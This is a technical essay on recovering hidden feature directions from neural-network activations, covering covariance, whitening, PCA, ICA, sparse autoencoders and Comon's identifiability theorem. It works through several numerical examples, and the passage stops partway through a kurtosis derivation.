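# Higher-order statistics and the identification of sparse latent features

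## What does it mean to recover hidden features from activations?

Higher-order statistics are the properties of a data set that its averages, variances and pairwise covariances don't capture. The best known are skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which measures roughly how much of its spread comes from rare, large values. Researchers in audio engineering, neuroscience and, more recently, the study of neural networks often need to recover hidden variables from several recorded signals, each a different mixture of those variables. Higher-order statistics are often enough to identify the hidden variables, even though the covariance of the recordings usually isn't.

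In a neural network, the recordings are activations. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. The layer that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Towards Monosemanticity* has 512 neurons, so every token (a word or part of a word) becomes a point in 512-dimensional space. Reading such a vector one neuron at a time works badly. For example, one neuron in their small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside networks, have therefore looked for better units, and most have settled on directions in this space.

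### Activations as a linear mixture

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a feature (a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog) as a direction in its activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the features are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. Only the map from feature strengths to activations is linear.

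*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) offers some direct evidence for this. When an image network was shown an elephant, a pink ball and then both together, the first two activation vectors added up to something close to the third. Ten further examples supported the pattern, which did not hold for the raw pixels. The paper also cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions about the data, a network trained perfectly to classify recovers the variables behind its inputs up to a linear transformation. The theorem assumes as many variables as dimensions, which may well be false of language models. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) points out that if the transformation is arbitrary, single neurons will almost certainly respond to combinations of variables, which is what people find.

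The hypothesis has known exceptions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list several, among them features that spread over more than one dimension, and they treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. What follows takes the approximation for granted and writes it as

x = As

Here x is the activation vector, with d entries, s is a vector of n hidden numbers, and A is a matrix with d rows and n columns. Multiplying A by s gives x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ, where aᵢ is the i-th column of A. Statisticians call the hidden numbers sources and A the mixing matrix. The names come from problems like separating the voices in recordings of a room made with several microphones. A source is a random variable in the statistical model, and a feature is its counterpart in a network. If the data have a constant offset, subtracting the average removes it.

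Suppose there are two neurons and two features, with directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1). An input with feature strengths s = (2, 0) produces the activations (2, 0), s = (0, 3) produces (3, 3), and s = (2, 3) produces (5, 3). The first neuron responds to both features. An observer sees a long list of activation pairs like (5, 3) but doesn't know the directions or the strengths.

### Which answers count as the same

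The mixing matrix is identifiable if no other matrix, combined with sources that meet the same assumptions, would generate the same distribution of x. This definition assumes unlimited data, so a larger sample cannot make an unidentifiable matrix identifiable.

Taken literally, no mixing matrix passes this test. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, writes out the reason. For any matrix P that reorders the sources and any matrix Λ that rescales them by non-zero factors,

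As = (APΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹s)

Doubling a column and halving its source leaves x unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both or reordering the columns and sources together. These ambiguities are harmless because the direction for French text still lies along the same line through activation space. By convention, "identifiable" therefore means identifiable up to order, sign and scale. Ambiguities that mix one feature's direction with another's are harmful. Gaussian sources have one of these, because rotating independent Gaussian variables with equal variances leaves their distribution unchanged.

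The features we recover depend on what we assume about s. Without any assumptions, A could be the identity matrix and s could be x itself. The equation would hold, and the features would be the neurons. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the hypothesis that features are directions does not by itself guarantee a unique dictionary (the usual name for A in this literature). Two common assumptions are that the sources are statistically independent, so that the values of some give no information about the others, and that they are sparse, meaning zero or nearly zero on most inputs. Neither is exactly true of text. For example, a passage in French is more likely than most to mention Paris, so features for French and Paris would not be independent.

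### Directions, coefficients and superposition

Recovering the directions, A, is a different task from recovering the coefficients, s. If A is square and invertible, knowing A is enough to compute s from x, since s = A⁻¹x. In the example above, the second coordinate is s₂ and the first minus the second is s₁, so (5, 3) can only have come from s = (2, 3).

This fails when there are more features than dimensions. Interpretability researchers call this situation superposition, and they call a dictionary with more columns than rows overcomplete. At most d directions can all be at right angles in a d-dimensional space, so reading off one feature picks up some interference from others. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features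 were sparse, it stored extra ones, because rarely active features seldom interfere with each other.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how recovery can fail. Three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and features take only positive values. If one feature is active, a simple nonlinear decoder recovers its strength exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so this case can't be distinguished from one where no features are active, even if A is known perfectly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves the broader result that, for some dictionaries, two methods of reading off coefficients can reconstruct the data equally well but disagree about which features are active.

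A neuron that responds to several features does not establish superposition. Shi and colleagues note that two features at right angles to each other, rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, also produce neurons that respond to both. In that case, rotating the axes back undoes the mixing completely. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

The subspace that the features span is much easier to find than their individual directions, but it isn't enough to identify them. When there are at least as many features as dimensions, the subspace is usually the whole activation space, so finding it provides no information. With fewer features it narrows the search, but the plane that contains the French direction and the dog direction also contains infinitely many others, nearly all of them blends of the two. Bricken and colleagues want features so that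 they can watch for a particular one, or change a model's behaviour predictably by turning one up or down. An edit along a blended direction alters both features at once. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) make the related point in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that two different dictionaries turn the same intended edit into different changes to the activations, which is a problem if the edit is supposed to remove something dangerous.

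### Covariance and what lies beyond it

The covariance matrix of x records how each pair of coordinates varies together, with the variances on its diagonal:

Σ = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ]

where E stands for the average over the data and μ is the mean of x. These are the second-order statistics, because each entry averages a product of two coordinates.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction along which the data vary most. This is the unit vector v that maximises

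vᵀΣv

PCA then finds the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and continues in the same way. It uses only Σ, and its directions are always perpendicular, whether or not the features are. In the two-neuron example the features lie 45 degrees apart, so PCA cannot return both.

Whitening is a change of coordinates that uses up the covariance:

y = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

The covariance of y is the identity matrix, so every direction in the new coordinates has variance one and PCA cannot distinguish between them. If the sources are independent and A is square and invertible, only a rotation and the harmless scales remain unknown after whitening. Here and below, "rotation" means multiplication by any orthogonal matrix, including reflections.

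Any further information has to come from higher-order statistics. For a single variable X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the skewness is

E[(X − μ)³] / σ³

It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for a feature that is usually absent and now and then strongly present. The excess kurtosis is

E[(X − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, which makes the Gaussian value zero. It is −1.2 for a uniform distribution, which is flat. It is 3 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails and often serves as a model of sparse signals.

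Both are rescaled cumulants. The cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … of X are the coefficients in the expansion

log E[exp(tX)] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2! + κ₃t³/3! + κ₄t⁴/4! + …

(Where the left side is infinite, a version with complex numbers defines as many cumulants as exist.) The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. Skewness is κ₃/σ³, and excess kurtosis is κ₄/σ⁴. Cumulants are useful because they add for independent variables, so κ₄(X + Y) = κ₄(X) + κ₄(Y) when X and Y are independent. Ordinary fourth moments don't add in this way, because even when X and Y also have mean zero, E[(X + Y)⁴] contains an extra term, 6E[X²]E[Y²]. Since an activation is a weighted sum of sources, Forré calls cumulants the natural bookkeeping device for this problem. Every cumulant of a Gaussian above the second is zero.

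### Three ways to look for the directions

Independent component analysis (ICA) seeks directions along which the projected data are statistically independent. Most versions whiten the data first, then search for the rotation that makes the output coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. A sum of independent variables usually looks more Gaussian than its parts, so the least Gaussian projections should be the unmixed ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as the sum of J(qᵀy) over the rows q of the rotation, where y is the whitened data and J is a contrast function such as a measure of non-Gaussianity.

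ICA and PCA can find the same subspace but choose different axes within it. FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, uses PCA for its whitening step. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies both methods to vectors representing pixels of the Earth's surface, the ICA components therefore span the same subspace as an equal number of principal components. The two methods account for the same fraction of the variance to within a thousandth.

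Sparse dictionary learning assumes that few features are active at a time, rather than that features are independent. The goal is to find a dictionary D and, for each activation vector x, coefficients ŝ such that Dŝ is close to x and most entries of ŝ are zero. Classical algorithms alternate between solving for the coefficients with D fixed and improving D with the coefficients fixed. D may be overcomplete, which standard ICA does not allow.

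Solving a fresh optimisation problem for every vector is slow, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces it with one learned formula. It is a small network with a single hidden layer:

ŝ = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),  x̂ = Dŝ + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and W, D, b and c are all learned. Training minimises the average over the data of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ŝ‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, weighted by λ. It is a proxy for the number of non-zero coefficients, which has no useful gradient for training. SAE training usually holds the columns of D at length one. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the network could lower its loss without becoming sparser by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening the columns to compensate. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, removes the penalty and keeps only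 the k largest coefficients.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 hidden units on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer. The formula is fast enough to use at that scale, but it may find worse coefficients than a search would. A separate problem is that D may be wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found in its experiments that using the slow search instead did not help, because the SAE's columns already pointed in the wrong directions.

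The methods use different statistics of the same activations. PCA uses only the covariance. ICA normally whitens the activations first, then chooses a rotation using the statistical structure that remains. The SAE loss contains no explicit covariance or cumulant, but its sparsity penalty depends on the shape of the whole distribution. If activations are mixtures of the form x = As, which of their statistics contain the information about the directions in A?

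## Why does the covariance leave a rotation undetermined?

The covariance of the activations contains some of the information about A, and a short calculation shows how much is missing. Suppose the sources have mean zero and are uncorrelated. Their scale is a matter of convention, so let each have variance 1. Then E[ssᵀ] is the identity matrix I, and the covariance of x = As is

Σ = E[xxᵀ] = A E[ssᵀ] Aᵀ = AAᵀ

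Now take any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning that QQᵀ = I, and replace A with AQ:

(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ

Replacing A with AQ, where Q is a rotation, leaves the covariance unchanged. The corresponding sources are Qᵀs, because (AQ)(Qᵀs) = As. Their covariance is QᵀQ = I, so they too are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Second-order statistics therefore can't distinguish A and s from AQ and Qᵀs.

If A is square and invertible, the covariance leaves only a rotation undetermined. Suppose another matrix B satisfies BBᵀ = AAᵀ. Then A⁻¹B is orthogonal, because its product with its transpose is A⁻¹BBᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀ = A⁻¹AAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀ = I, so B is A times a rotation.

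Counting equations and unknowns also shows that the covariance leaves a rotation undetermined. A square matrix A has d² entries, but a covariance matrix is symmetric and has only d(d + 1)/2 distinct ones. The difference, d(d − 1)/2, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in d dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, A has 262,144 entries and the covariance gives 131,328 equations, so 130,816 angles remain unknown.

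When there are more features than dimensions, the covariance doesn't even determine how many features there are. Three uncorrelated features of variance 1, with directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, produce data whose covariance is 1.5 times the identity. Two uncorrelated features at right angles, each with variance 1.5, produce the same covariance.

### What whitening removes

Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, proves that whitening leaves only a rotation unknown. For sources of variance 1 the proof takes two lines. The whitened data are

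y = Σ^(−1/2)x = Σ^(−1/2)As = Ãs

and the new mixing matrix satisfies

ÃÃᵀ = Σ^(−1/2)AAᵀΣ^(−1/2) = Σ^(−1/2)ΣΣ^(−1/2) = I

So à is orthogonal. Whoever finds this rotation can recover the original matrix as A = Σ^(1/2)Ã.

*Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage* (Ogawa and Matsumoto, 2026) describes the remaining freedom as a stabilizer, the set of transformations that leave a chosen collection of statistics unchanged. After whitening, the stabilizer of the covariance contains the whole continuous family of rotations. Identifying A means adding statistics until only the harmless transformations remain. With the variances set to 1, these are the finitely many reorderings and sign flips (eight for two sources).

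### Gaussian sources

The calculations so far assumed only that the sources are uncorrelated, so they hold for sources of any distribution. They show that the covariance does not depend on Q, and for Gaussian sources, nothing else in the data does either.

The reason is that the mean and covariance of a Gaussian vector fix its whole distribution. Forré works with the characteristic function, E[exp(i tᵀx)], which determines the distribution of any random vector. For a Gaussian vector it equals

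exp(i tᵀμ − ½ tᵀΣt)

A Gaussian density depends only on its mean μ and covariance Σ. If s is Gaussian, so is x = As, and its distribution depends on A only through AAᵀ. Replacing A with AQ, where Q is a rotation, therefore leaves the distribution of x unchanged, including its skewness and kurtosis. The alternative sources Qᵀs are also independent Gaussians, so assuming independence doesn't rule them out. No algorithm can recover A from any number of independent samples of such data.

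The rotation remains undetermined even when the sources have different variances, because any difference in variance can be moved into the lengths of the columns of A, and the derivation then applies as before. Unequal variances help only if something is already known about the columns, such as that they are perpendicular.

Younes points out that when some of the sources are not Gaussian, the undetermined rotations can mix only the Gaussian sources with each other, leaving the rest unchanged. With a single Gaussian source, no such mixing is possible.

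If two sources are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and A is the identity, the data sit at the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1). Rotating by 45 degrees moves them to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). Both data sets have identity covariance, but they look different when plotted. In the rotated set, the two coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent, since whenever one is zero the other is not.

This difference is useful because we assume the sources are independent. Ogawa and Matsumoto show that non-Gaussian data are not enough by themselves, because without any condition on the sources we can always write the same data as (AQ)(Qᵀs) and call Qᵀs the sources. In the coin example, an observer can reject the 45-degree alternative by requiring the sources to be independent, but not by requiring only that they be uncorrelated.

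### Maxwell's theorem

Rotating a vector of independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variances doesn't change its distribution. Conversely, if a random vector has independent components and no rotation changes its distribution, then its components are Gaussian with mean zero and equal variances. John Herschel proved this converse, known as Maxwell's theorem, in 1850, and James Clerk Maxwell used it ten years later to derive the distribution of velocities in a gas.

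When the vector has a smooth, positive density, the proof takes a few lines. In two dimensions, independence means that the joint density is a product p(u)q(v). Rotation invariance means that it depends only on u² + v², and since swapping the axes changes nothing, p and q are the same function. That function is also symmetric about zero, so log p(u) can be written as f(u²), and for all non-negative a and b

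f(a) + f(b) = h(a + b)

for some function h. Setting b = 0 gives h(a) = f(a) + f(0), and therefore f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0). The only smooth functions with this property are straight lines. So log p(u) is a constant plus a multiple of u², the multiple has to be negative for the probabilities to add up to one, and p is a Gaussian density.

Rotation invariance and independent coordinates together imply a Gaussian distribution, but neither is enough alone. Points spread evenly over a disc have a rotation-invariant distribution that is not Gaussian. Their coordinates are dependent, because a point near the right-hand edge must have a small vertical coordinate. Coin flips are independent, but their joint distribution is neither rotation-invariant nor Gaussian.

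The theorem means that Gaussian sources are the only independent sources for which no rotation changes the distribution of the whitened data. For non-Gaussian sources, at least one rotation changes it, but this is not enough to identify A. Identifying A requires that no rotation mixing the sources produces another independent set, and proving this takes a stronger theorem about non-Gaussian variables.

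### Two features 60 degrees apart

Since PCA uses only the covariance, it has to choose one of the many matrices that fit, and it chooses the one with perpendicular columns. Suppose two uncorrelated features of variance 1 have directions at 0 and 60 degrees:

a₁ = (1, 0),  a₂ = (0.5, 0.866)

The covariance matrix is

Σ = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ = [1.25, 0.433; 0.433, 0.75]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The variance of the data along a direction at angle θ is cos²θ + cos²(θ − 60°). This is greatest at 30 degrees, where it equals 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, and smallest at 120 degrees, where it equals 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The principal components therefore lie at 30 and 120 degrees, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and neither is a feature. The first lies halfway between the two features and the second is 60 degrees from both (counting a direction and its opposite as the same line).

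Projecting the data onto the components shows what each of them measures:

first component: 0.866(s₁ + s₂)
second component: 0.5(s₂ − s₁)

If s₁ were the strength of a feature for French text and s₂ the strength of a feature for dogs, the first component would respond to either one, and the second would respond to the difference between them. Someone reading the inputs that most strongly activate the first component would find French passages, passages about dogs, and French passages about dogs, and might well invent a single concept to cover all three.

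More data would not correct this, because two perpendicular features at 30 and 120 degrees, with variances 1.5 and 0.5, have the same covariance matrix, and PCA would be right for them. Another pair of columns, one of length 1.18 at 19 degrees and one of length 0.77 at 90 degrees, fits equally well, so choosing between these descriptions requires something other than Σ.

In the example, a rotation of the kind derived above turns the features into the principal components. Multiplying A by a 45-degree rotation gives the columns (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2, which are the principal directions scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues. The same rotation works for any angle α between two features of equal variance, because their principal components lie along their sum and difference, with eigenvalues 1 + cos α and 1 − cos α.

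### When PCA is right

PCA recovers the features if their directions are perpendicular, the features are uncorrelated, and their variances all differ. Let the columns of A have length one and let the features have variances v₁, …, vₙ. Then

Σ = v₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + vₙaₙaₙᵀ

When the aᵢ are perpendicular, Σaᵢ = vᵢaᵢ, so each feature direction is an eigenvector of Σ and its variance is the eigenvalue. An eigenvector whose eigenvalue differs from all the others is unique up to sign and scale, so it must be a feature direction. This argument doesn't require the sources to be non-Gaussian or even independent.

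The condition on the variances matters because two perpendicular features with the same variance form a round cloud, and every direction in their plane is then an eigenvector. PCA therefore returns randomly rotated axes within each group of equal-variance components (Kanavati, 2023, *σ-PCA*). If three perpendicular features have variances 4, 1 and 1, PCA finds the first and an arbitrary pair of axes for the other two. Kanavati's method, a nonlinear form of PCA, resolves these groups by also maximising statistical independence, which uses information beyond the covariance.

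In a finite sample, variances that are merely close cause much the same trouble. For N independent samples of Gaussian data, the typical error in the angle between two principal axes with variances v₁ and v₂ is about

√(v₁v₂/N) / |v₁ − v₂|

radians, as long as the result is small. With 10,000 samples and variances of 1 and 2, this is 0.014 radians, or less than a degree. With variances of 1 and 1.01 the formula gives a full radian, which is well outside the range where it is accurate and means that the estimated axes are close to arbitrary.

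Perpendicularity is the more serious assumption for neural networks. It is an assumption about A that we can't test from the covariance, because every covariance matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors whether or not the features are perpendicular. Under superposition the assumption is false, since the features can't all be perpendicular.

### A second covariance matrix

Second-order statistics can do much better if there is more than one covariance matrix to work with. Suppose the same sources pass through the same A under two conditions, and only their variances change:

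Σ₁ = AD₁Aᵀ,  Σ₂ = AD₂Aᵀ

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of variances. Whitening with Σ₁ leaves an unknown rotation, as before. Applying the same whitening to Σ₂ gives a second matrix, Σ₁^(−1/2)Σ₂Σ₁^(−1/2), which is not in general the identity. Its eigenvectors are the columns of the missing rotation.

Both steps can be done at once by solving a generalised eigenvalue problem, which asks for vectors v and numbers λ such that

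Σ₂v = λΣ₁v

Let v be the i-th row of A⁻¹, written as a column. It is perpendicular to every feature direction except aᵢ, so Σ₁v and Σ₂v are both multiples of aᵢ, scaled by the i-th variances in D₁ and D₂ respectively, and λ is the ratio of the two variances. If all the ratios differ, the rows of A⁻¹ are the only solutions up to scale. Each v recovers one source from the data, and Σ₁v gives that source's feature direction.

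Take the two features at 0 and 60 degrees again, and suppose that in a second condition the variance of the first rises to 4:

Σ₂ = [4.25, 0.433; 0.433, 0.75]

PCA on this matrix alone puts the leading component at about 7 degrees, which matches neither feature. The generalised problem has the solutions v = (0.866, −0.5) with λ = 4 and v = (0, 1) with λ = 1. Multiplying them by Σ₁ gives (0.866, 0) and (0.433, 0.75), which lie at exactly 0 and 60 degrees, the directions of the two features. Two covariance matrices therefore identify the features, even though the features are not perpendicular, have equal variances in the first condition, and may be Gaussian.

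This doesn't contradict the result on Gaussian sources, which concerned samples from a single distribution. Here the observer also knows which condition each sample came from. Pooling the samples and discarding the labels would leave only one covariance matrix.

Time can play the same role as a change of condition. In a time series, the covariance between x at one moment and x τ steps later is AΛ_τAᵀ, where Λ_τ is diagonal as long as different sources are uncorrelated at that lag. The AMUSE algorithm (Algorithm for Multiple Unknown Signals Extraction) uses the ordinary covariance and one lagged covariance as its two matrices. Miettinen, Illner and colleagues (2014), in *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices*, note that the sources may then all be Gaussian, provided their autocovariances at the chosen lag all differ. Nobody knows in advance whether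 they do, so the choice of lag can matter a great deal. For example, three sources in which each value is 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise have autocorrelations of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 at lag one. At lag five they are 0.0003, 0.08 and 0.59, and the first two are hard to tell apart.

SOBI (Second Order Blind Identification) reduces this risk by using several lags together, since two sources that look alike at one lag can still be separated at another. After whitening, it searches for the single rotation that makes all the lagged covariance matrices as nearly diagonal as possible, a procedure called joint diagonalisation. One rotation would diagonalise them all if the covariances were exact, but none does when they are estimated, so the algorithm minimises the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries.

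Ogawa and Matsumoto tested the idea on three Gaussian sources with the coefficients above, using 100,000 time steps and 50 repetitions. To check whether any rotation was still poorly determined, they measured how sensitive the lagged covariances were to the small rotation that affects them least. This sensitivity was low with one lag and rose as they added more, levelling off towards seven. Separation was already good with one lag, and adding more made little difference. When they instead used fourth-order statistics on sources without time structure, the sensitivity fell sharply as the sources became Gaussian.

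Even when unlimited data would identify the sources, a finite sample may not give a usable estimate. The tutorial *Blind Source Separation* (2016) warns that sources with different but similar power spectra can be separated in theory but not reliably in practice. In *Blind Source Separation via Generalized Eigenvalue Decomposition*, Parra and Sajda (2003) implemented the two-matrix method in two lines of code and ran it on speech and brain recordings, but they also say that it is not robust to estimation errors.

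The problem grows with the number of sources. Two conditions give each source one variance ratio, and d ratios have to share a line, so in a bounded range their typical spacing shrinks like 1/d. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Is a Riesz Energy*, work out the consequences for Gaussian sources. They describe each source by its profile of variances across K conditions, scaled to average one, and measure how distinguishable sources i and j are by

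Sᵢⱼ = (1/K) Σₖ (pᵢ(k) − pⱼ(k))² / (pᵢ(k)pⱼ(k))

where pᵢ(k) is the variance of source i in condition k. This is zero exactly when the profiles coincide, in which case no amount of data separates the pair. Adding up 1/Sᵢⱼ over all the other sources j gives the order of the smallest sample that could locate source i. Even when the profiles are spread out as well as possible, that number grows as d² with two conditions, d log d with three and d with four or more.

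The gain comes from spreading the profiles over more dimensions, so eight conditions whose profiles all fall on one line scale no better than two. Merging the matrices into one weighted sum and then solving a single eigenvalue problem also loses the gain, because it projects the profiles back onto a line, which joint diagonalisation avoids.

### What network activations would have to satisfy

For a language model, the two conditions might be prose and code, or two sets of documents on different subjects. One could also compute lagged covariances, using token position in place of time. Either approach would identify features only under fairly strict requirements.

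The directions in A must be the same in both conditions. This is plausible for one layer of a network with fixed weights if the linear representation hypothesis holds in both conditions and features don't change direction with context.

The features must also be uncorrelated within each condition and, in the lagged version, across positions as well. Real features are often correlated, as with French and Paris, and this can cause sizeable errors. Suppose two perpendicular features are uncorrelated with variance 1 in the first condition, but have variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 in the second. The generalised eigenvalue problem then returns directions 17 degrees away from the true ones. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) studies a model in which the sources keep a fixed pattern of correlations while their scales change between domains, and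 finds that identifying A takes many more domains than when the sources are uncorrelated.

Two features can be separated only if they respond differently to the change of condition. Features that are equally common and equally strong in prose and code would all have a variance ratio of 1 and would remain mixed. Even if no two ratios were equal, 512 of them between 0.5 and 2 would be only about 0.003 apart on average.

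Finally, the eigenvalue method requires that there be no more features than dimensions, because the eigenvalue problem has at most d independent solutions. A tensor decomposition of the covariances can sometimes avoid this limit. Each covariance matrix is a sum of the terms aᵢaᵢᵀ weighted by the variances in that condition, and with enough conditions the decomposition can sometimes recover the terms even when they outnumber the dimensions. UDSEP, the algorithm in *Blind Separation of Underdetermined Instantaneous Mixtures of Non-stationary Sources*, estimates mixing matrices this way for recordings with more signals than sensors.

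Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, solved a generalised eigenvalue problem on language-model activations to find a subspace that paraphrasing barely affects. They recorded how the activation vector at a prompt's last token changed when they paraphrased the prompt and when they changed its meaning. From these changes they computed two matrices of second-order statistics and looked for directions along which activations vary a lot with meaning but little with wording. They then replaced the leading eigenvectors with an orthogonal basis for their span. This suits their aim, but it discards any information the individual eigenvectors might have held about single features.

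An unlabelled, shuffled collection of activations has only one covariance matrix. Parra and Sajda's method can still be used on such data if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, because the second matrix it needs can be computed from fourth-order statistics.

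## How do higher-order statistics fix the rotation?

Whitening leaves the data in the form y = Qs, where Q is an unknown rotation and the sources are independent with mean zero and variance 1. For the two-matrix method, one choice of second matrix is a covariance in which each sample counts in proportion to its squared length:

E[‖y‖² yyᵀ] = QDQᵀ

Independence makes D diagonal. Its i-th entry is kᵢ + n + 2, where kᵢ is the excess kurtosis of source i and n is the number of sources. If the kurtoses all differ, the eigenvectors of QDQᵀ are the columns of Q. If two are equal, any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane of those two sources are eigenvectors, so the matrix doesn't determine those two columns. PCA has the same problem with equal variances. Sources with the same distribution have the same kurtosis, so this would be a serious restriction, but it comes from using a single matrix.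 The rest of the distribution contains enough information to remove it.

### Comon's theorem

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, settled when independence is enough. Let x = As, where A is square and invertible and the sources are independent, non-constant, and at most one of them Gaussian. If x = Bs′ for another invertible matrix B and other independent sources s′, then

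B = APΛ

where P reorders the columns and Λ rescales them. In other words, A is identifiable up to order, sign and scale. Forré proves a version that needs no finite moments and imposes the limit on Gaussian sources on only one of the two descriptions. The limit itself can't be relaxed. *Identifiability* holds, as *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) puts the theorem, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

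The proof relies on an older result about sums of random variables, the Darmois-Skitovich theorem. Take independent variables s₁, …, sₙ and form two weighted sums of them:

L₁ = α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ,  L₂ = β₁s₁ + … + βₙsₙ

If L₁ and L₂ are independent of each other, then every sⱼ that has a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

To prove Comon's theorem, we scale both sets of sources to variance 1, so that s′ = Rs for some rotation R. If the j-th column of R has non-zero entries in two rows, i and k, then sⱼ contributes to both s′ᵢ and s′ₖ. Since these are independent, sⱼ must be Gaussian. The column of a non-Gaussian source therefore has a single non-zero entry, which is +1 or −1 because the columns of a rotation have length one. This covers every column unless one source is Gaussian. In that case, its column is perpendicular to the other n − 1 columns, which lie along n − 1 different axes,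 so it lies along the remaining axis. R can therefore only reorder the sources and flip their signs.

This argument requires only that the outputs be pairwise independent. So when the true sources are fully independent, any rotation that makes the outputs pairwise independent also makes them fully independent.

### Why mixing makes non-Gaussian sources dependent

For two sources, the Darmois-Skitovich theorem takes only some calculus. Rotate the sources by an angle θ, and write c for cos θ and r for sin θ:

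y₁ = cs₁ + rs₂,  y₂ = −rs₁ + cs₂

Let K₁(t) = log E[exp(ts₁)], the function whose expansion gives the cumulants of s₁, and define K₂ in the same way. Because s₁ and s₂ are independent,

log E[exp(ty₁ + uy₂)] = K₁(ct − ru) + K₂(rt + cu)

If y₁ and y₂ are independent too, the left side is a function of t plus a function of u. Differentiating it once with respect to each must then give zero:

cr[K₂″(rt + cu) − K₁″(ct − ru)] = 0

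Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, cr is not zero, so the two second derivatives are equal for all small t and u. But their arguments can take any pair of small values independently of each other. The only way for K₁″ and K₂″ to agree at every such pair is for both to equal the same constant. K₁ and K₂ are then quadratic, every cumulant above the second vanishes, and both sources are Gaussian. (Where the exponential averages are infinite, the characteristic function does the same job, as long as the variances are finite.)

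*Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis* gives a short proof of Comon's theorem using a similar idea. Variables are independent exactly when the mixed second derivatives of their log density vanish locally, so one can test whether rotated variables are independent by differentiating their log density.

The proof is harder when the two sums contain many sources. The standard proof takes repeated differences of the equation above, eliminating one source each time, until the remaining functions have to be polynomials. By a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, the logarithm of a characteristic function can be a polynomial only if its degree is at most two, which is the Gaussian case. The proof also uses Cramér's theorem, by which a sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian only if every variable in it is. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem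 and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, point out that this doesn't contradict the central limit theorem. A sum of non-Gaussian variables approaches a Gaussian as their number grows, but no finite sum is exactly Gaussian. With a thousand non-Gaussian features, the difference may still be too small to measure.

Mark Kac and Sergei Bernstein had proved the special case of a sum and a difference by 1941. Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich independently published the general theorem in 1953, in statistical work on what distinguishes the Gaussian distribution. Signal-processing researchers came to the problem separately. According to Pavan and Miranda, Ans, Hérault and Jutten showed in 1985 that nonlinear structures could separate mixed signals, before anyone could explain why, and Comon connected their problem with the 1953 theorem. Eriksson and Koivunen later extended the conditions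 to complex-valued signals in *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, and treated mixtures with more sources than dimensions in other work. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, suggest that the field developed slowly because classical statistics usually assumed Gaussian variables, for which this approach fails.

### Kurtosis along a direction

Comon's theorem guarantees that only one rotation fits, up to order and sign, but doesn't give a way to find it. Kurtosis provides a method, along with a second proof of uniqueness for sources whose kurtosis is not zero.

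Take a unit vector w in the whitened space and let u = Qᵀw, so that u₁, …, uₙ are the coordinates of w along the source axes. The projection of the data onto w is

wᵀy = u₁s₁ + … + uₙsₙ

Its variance is u₁² + … + uₙ² = 1 whatever the direction. Fourth cumulants also add over independent variables, but multiplying a variable by uᵢ multiplies its fourth cumulant by uᵢ⁴. The excess kurtosis of the projection is therefore

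u₁⁴k₁ + … + uₙ⁴kₙ

and this does depend on the direction. Let k be the largest of the kᵢ and suppose it is positive. Then

Σuᵢ⁴kᵢ ≤ k Σuᵢ⁴ ≤ k

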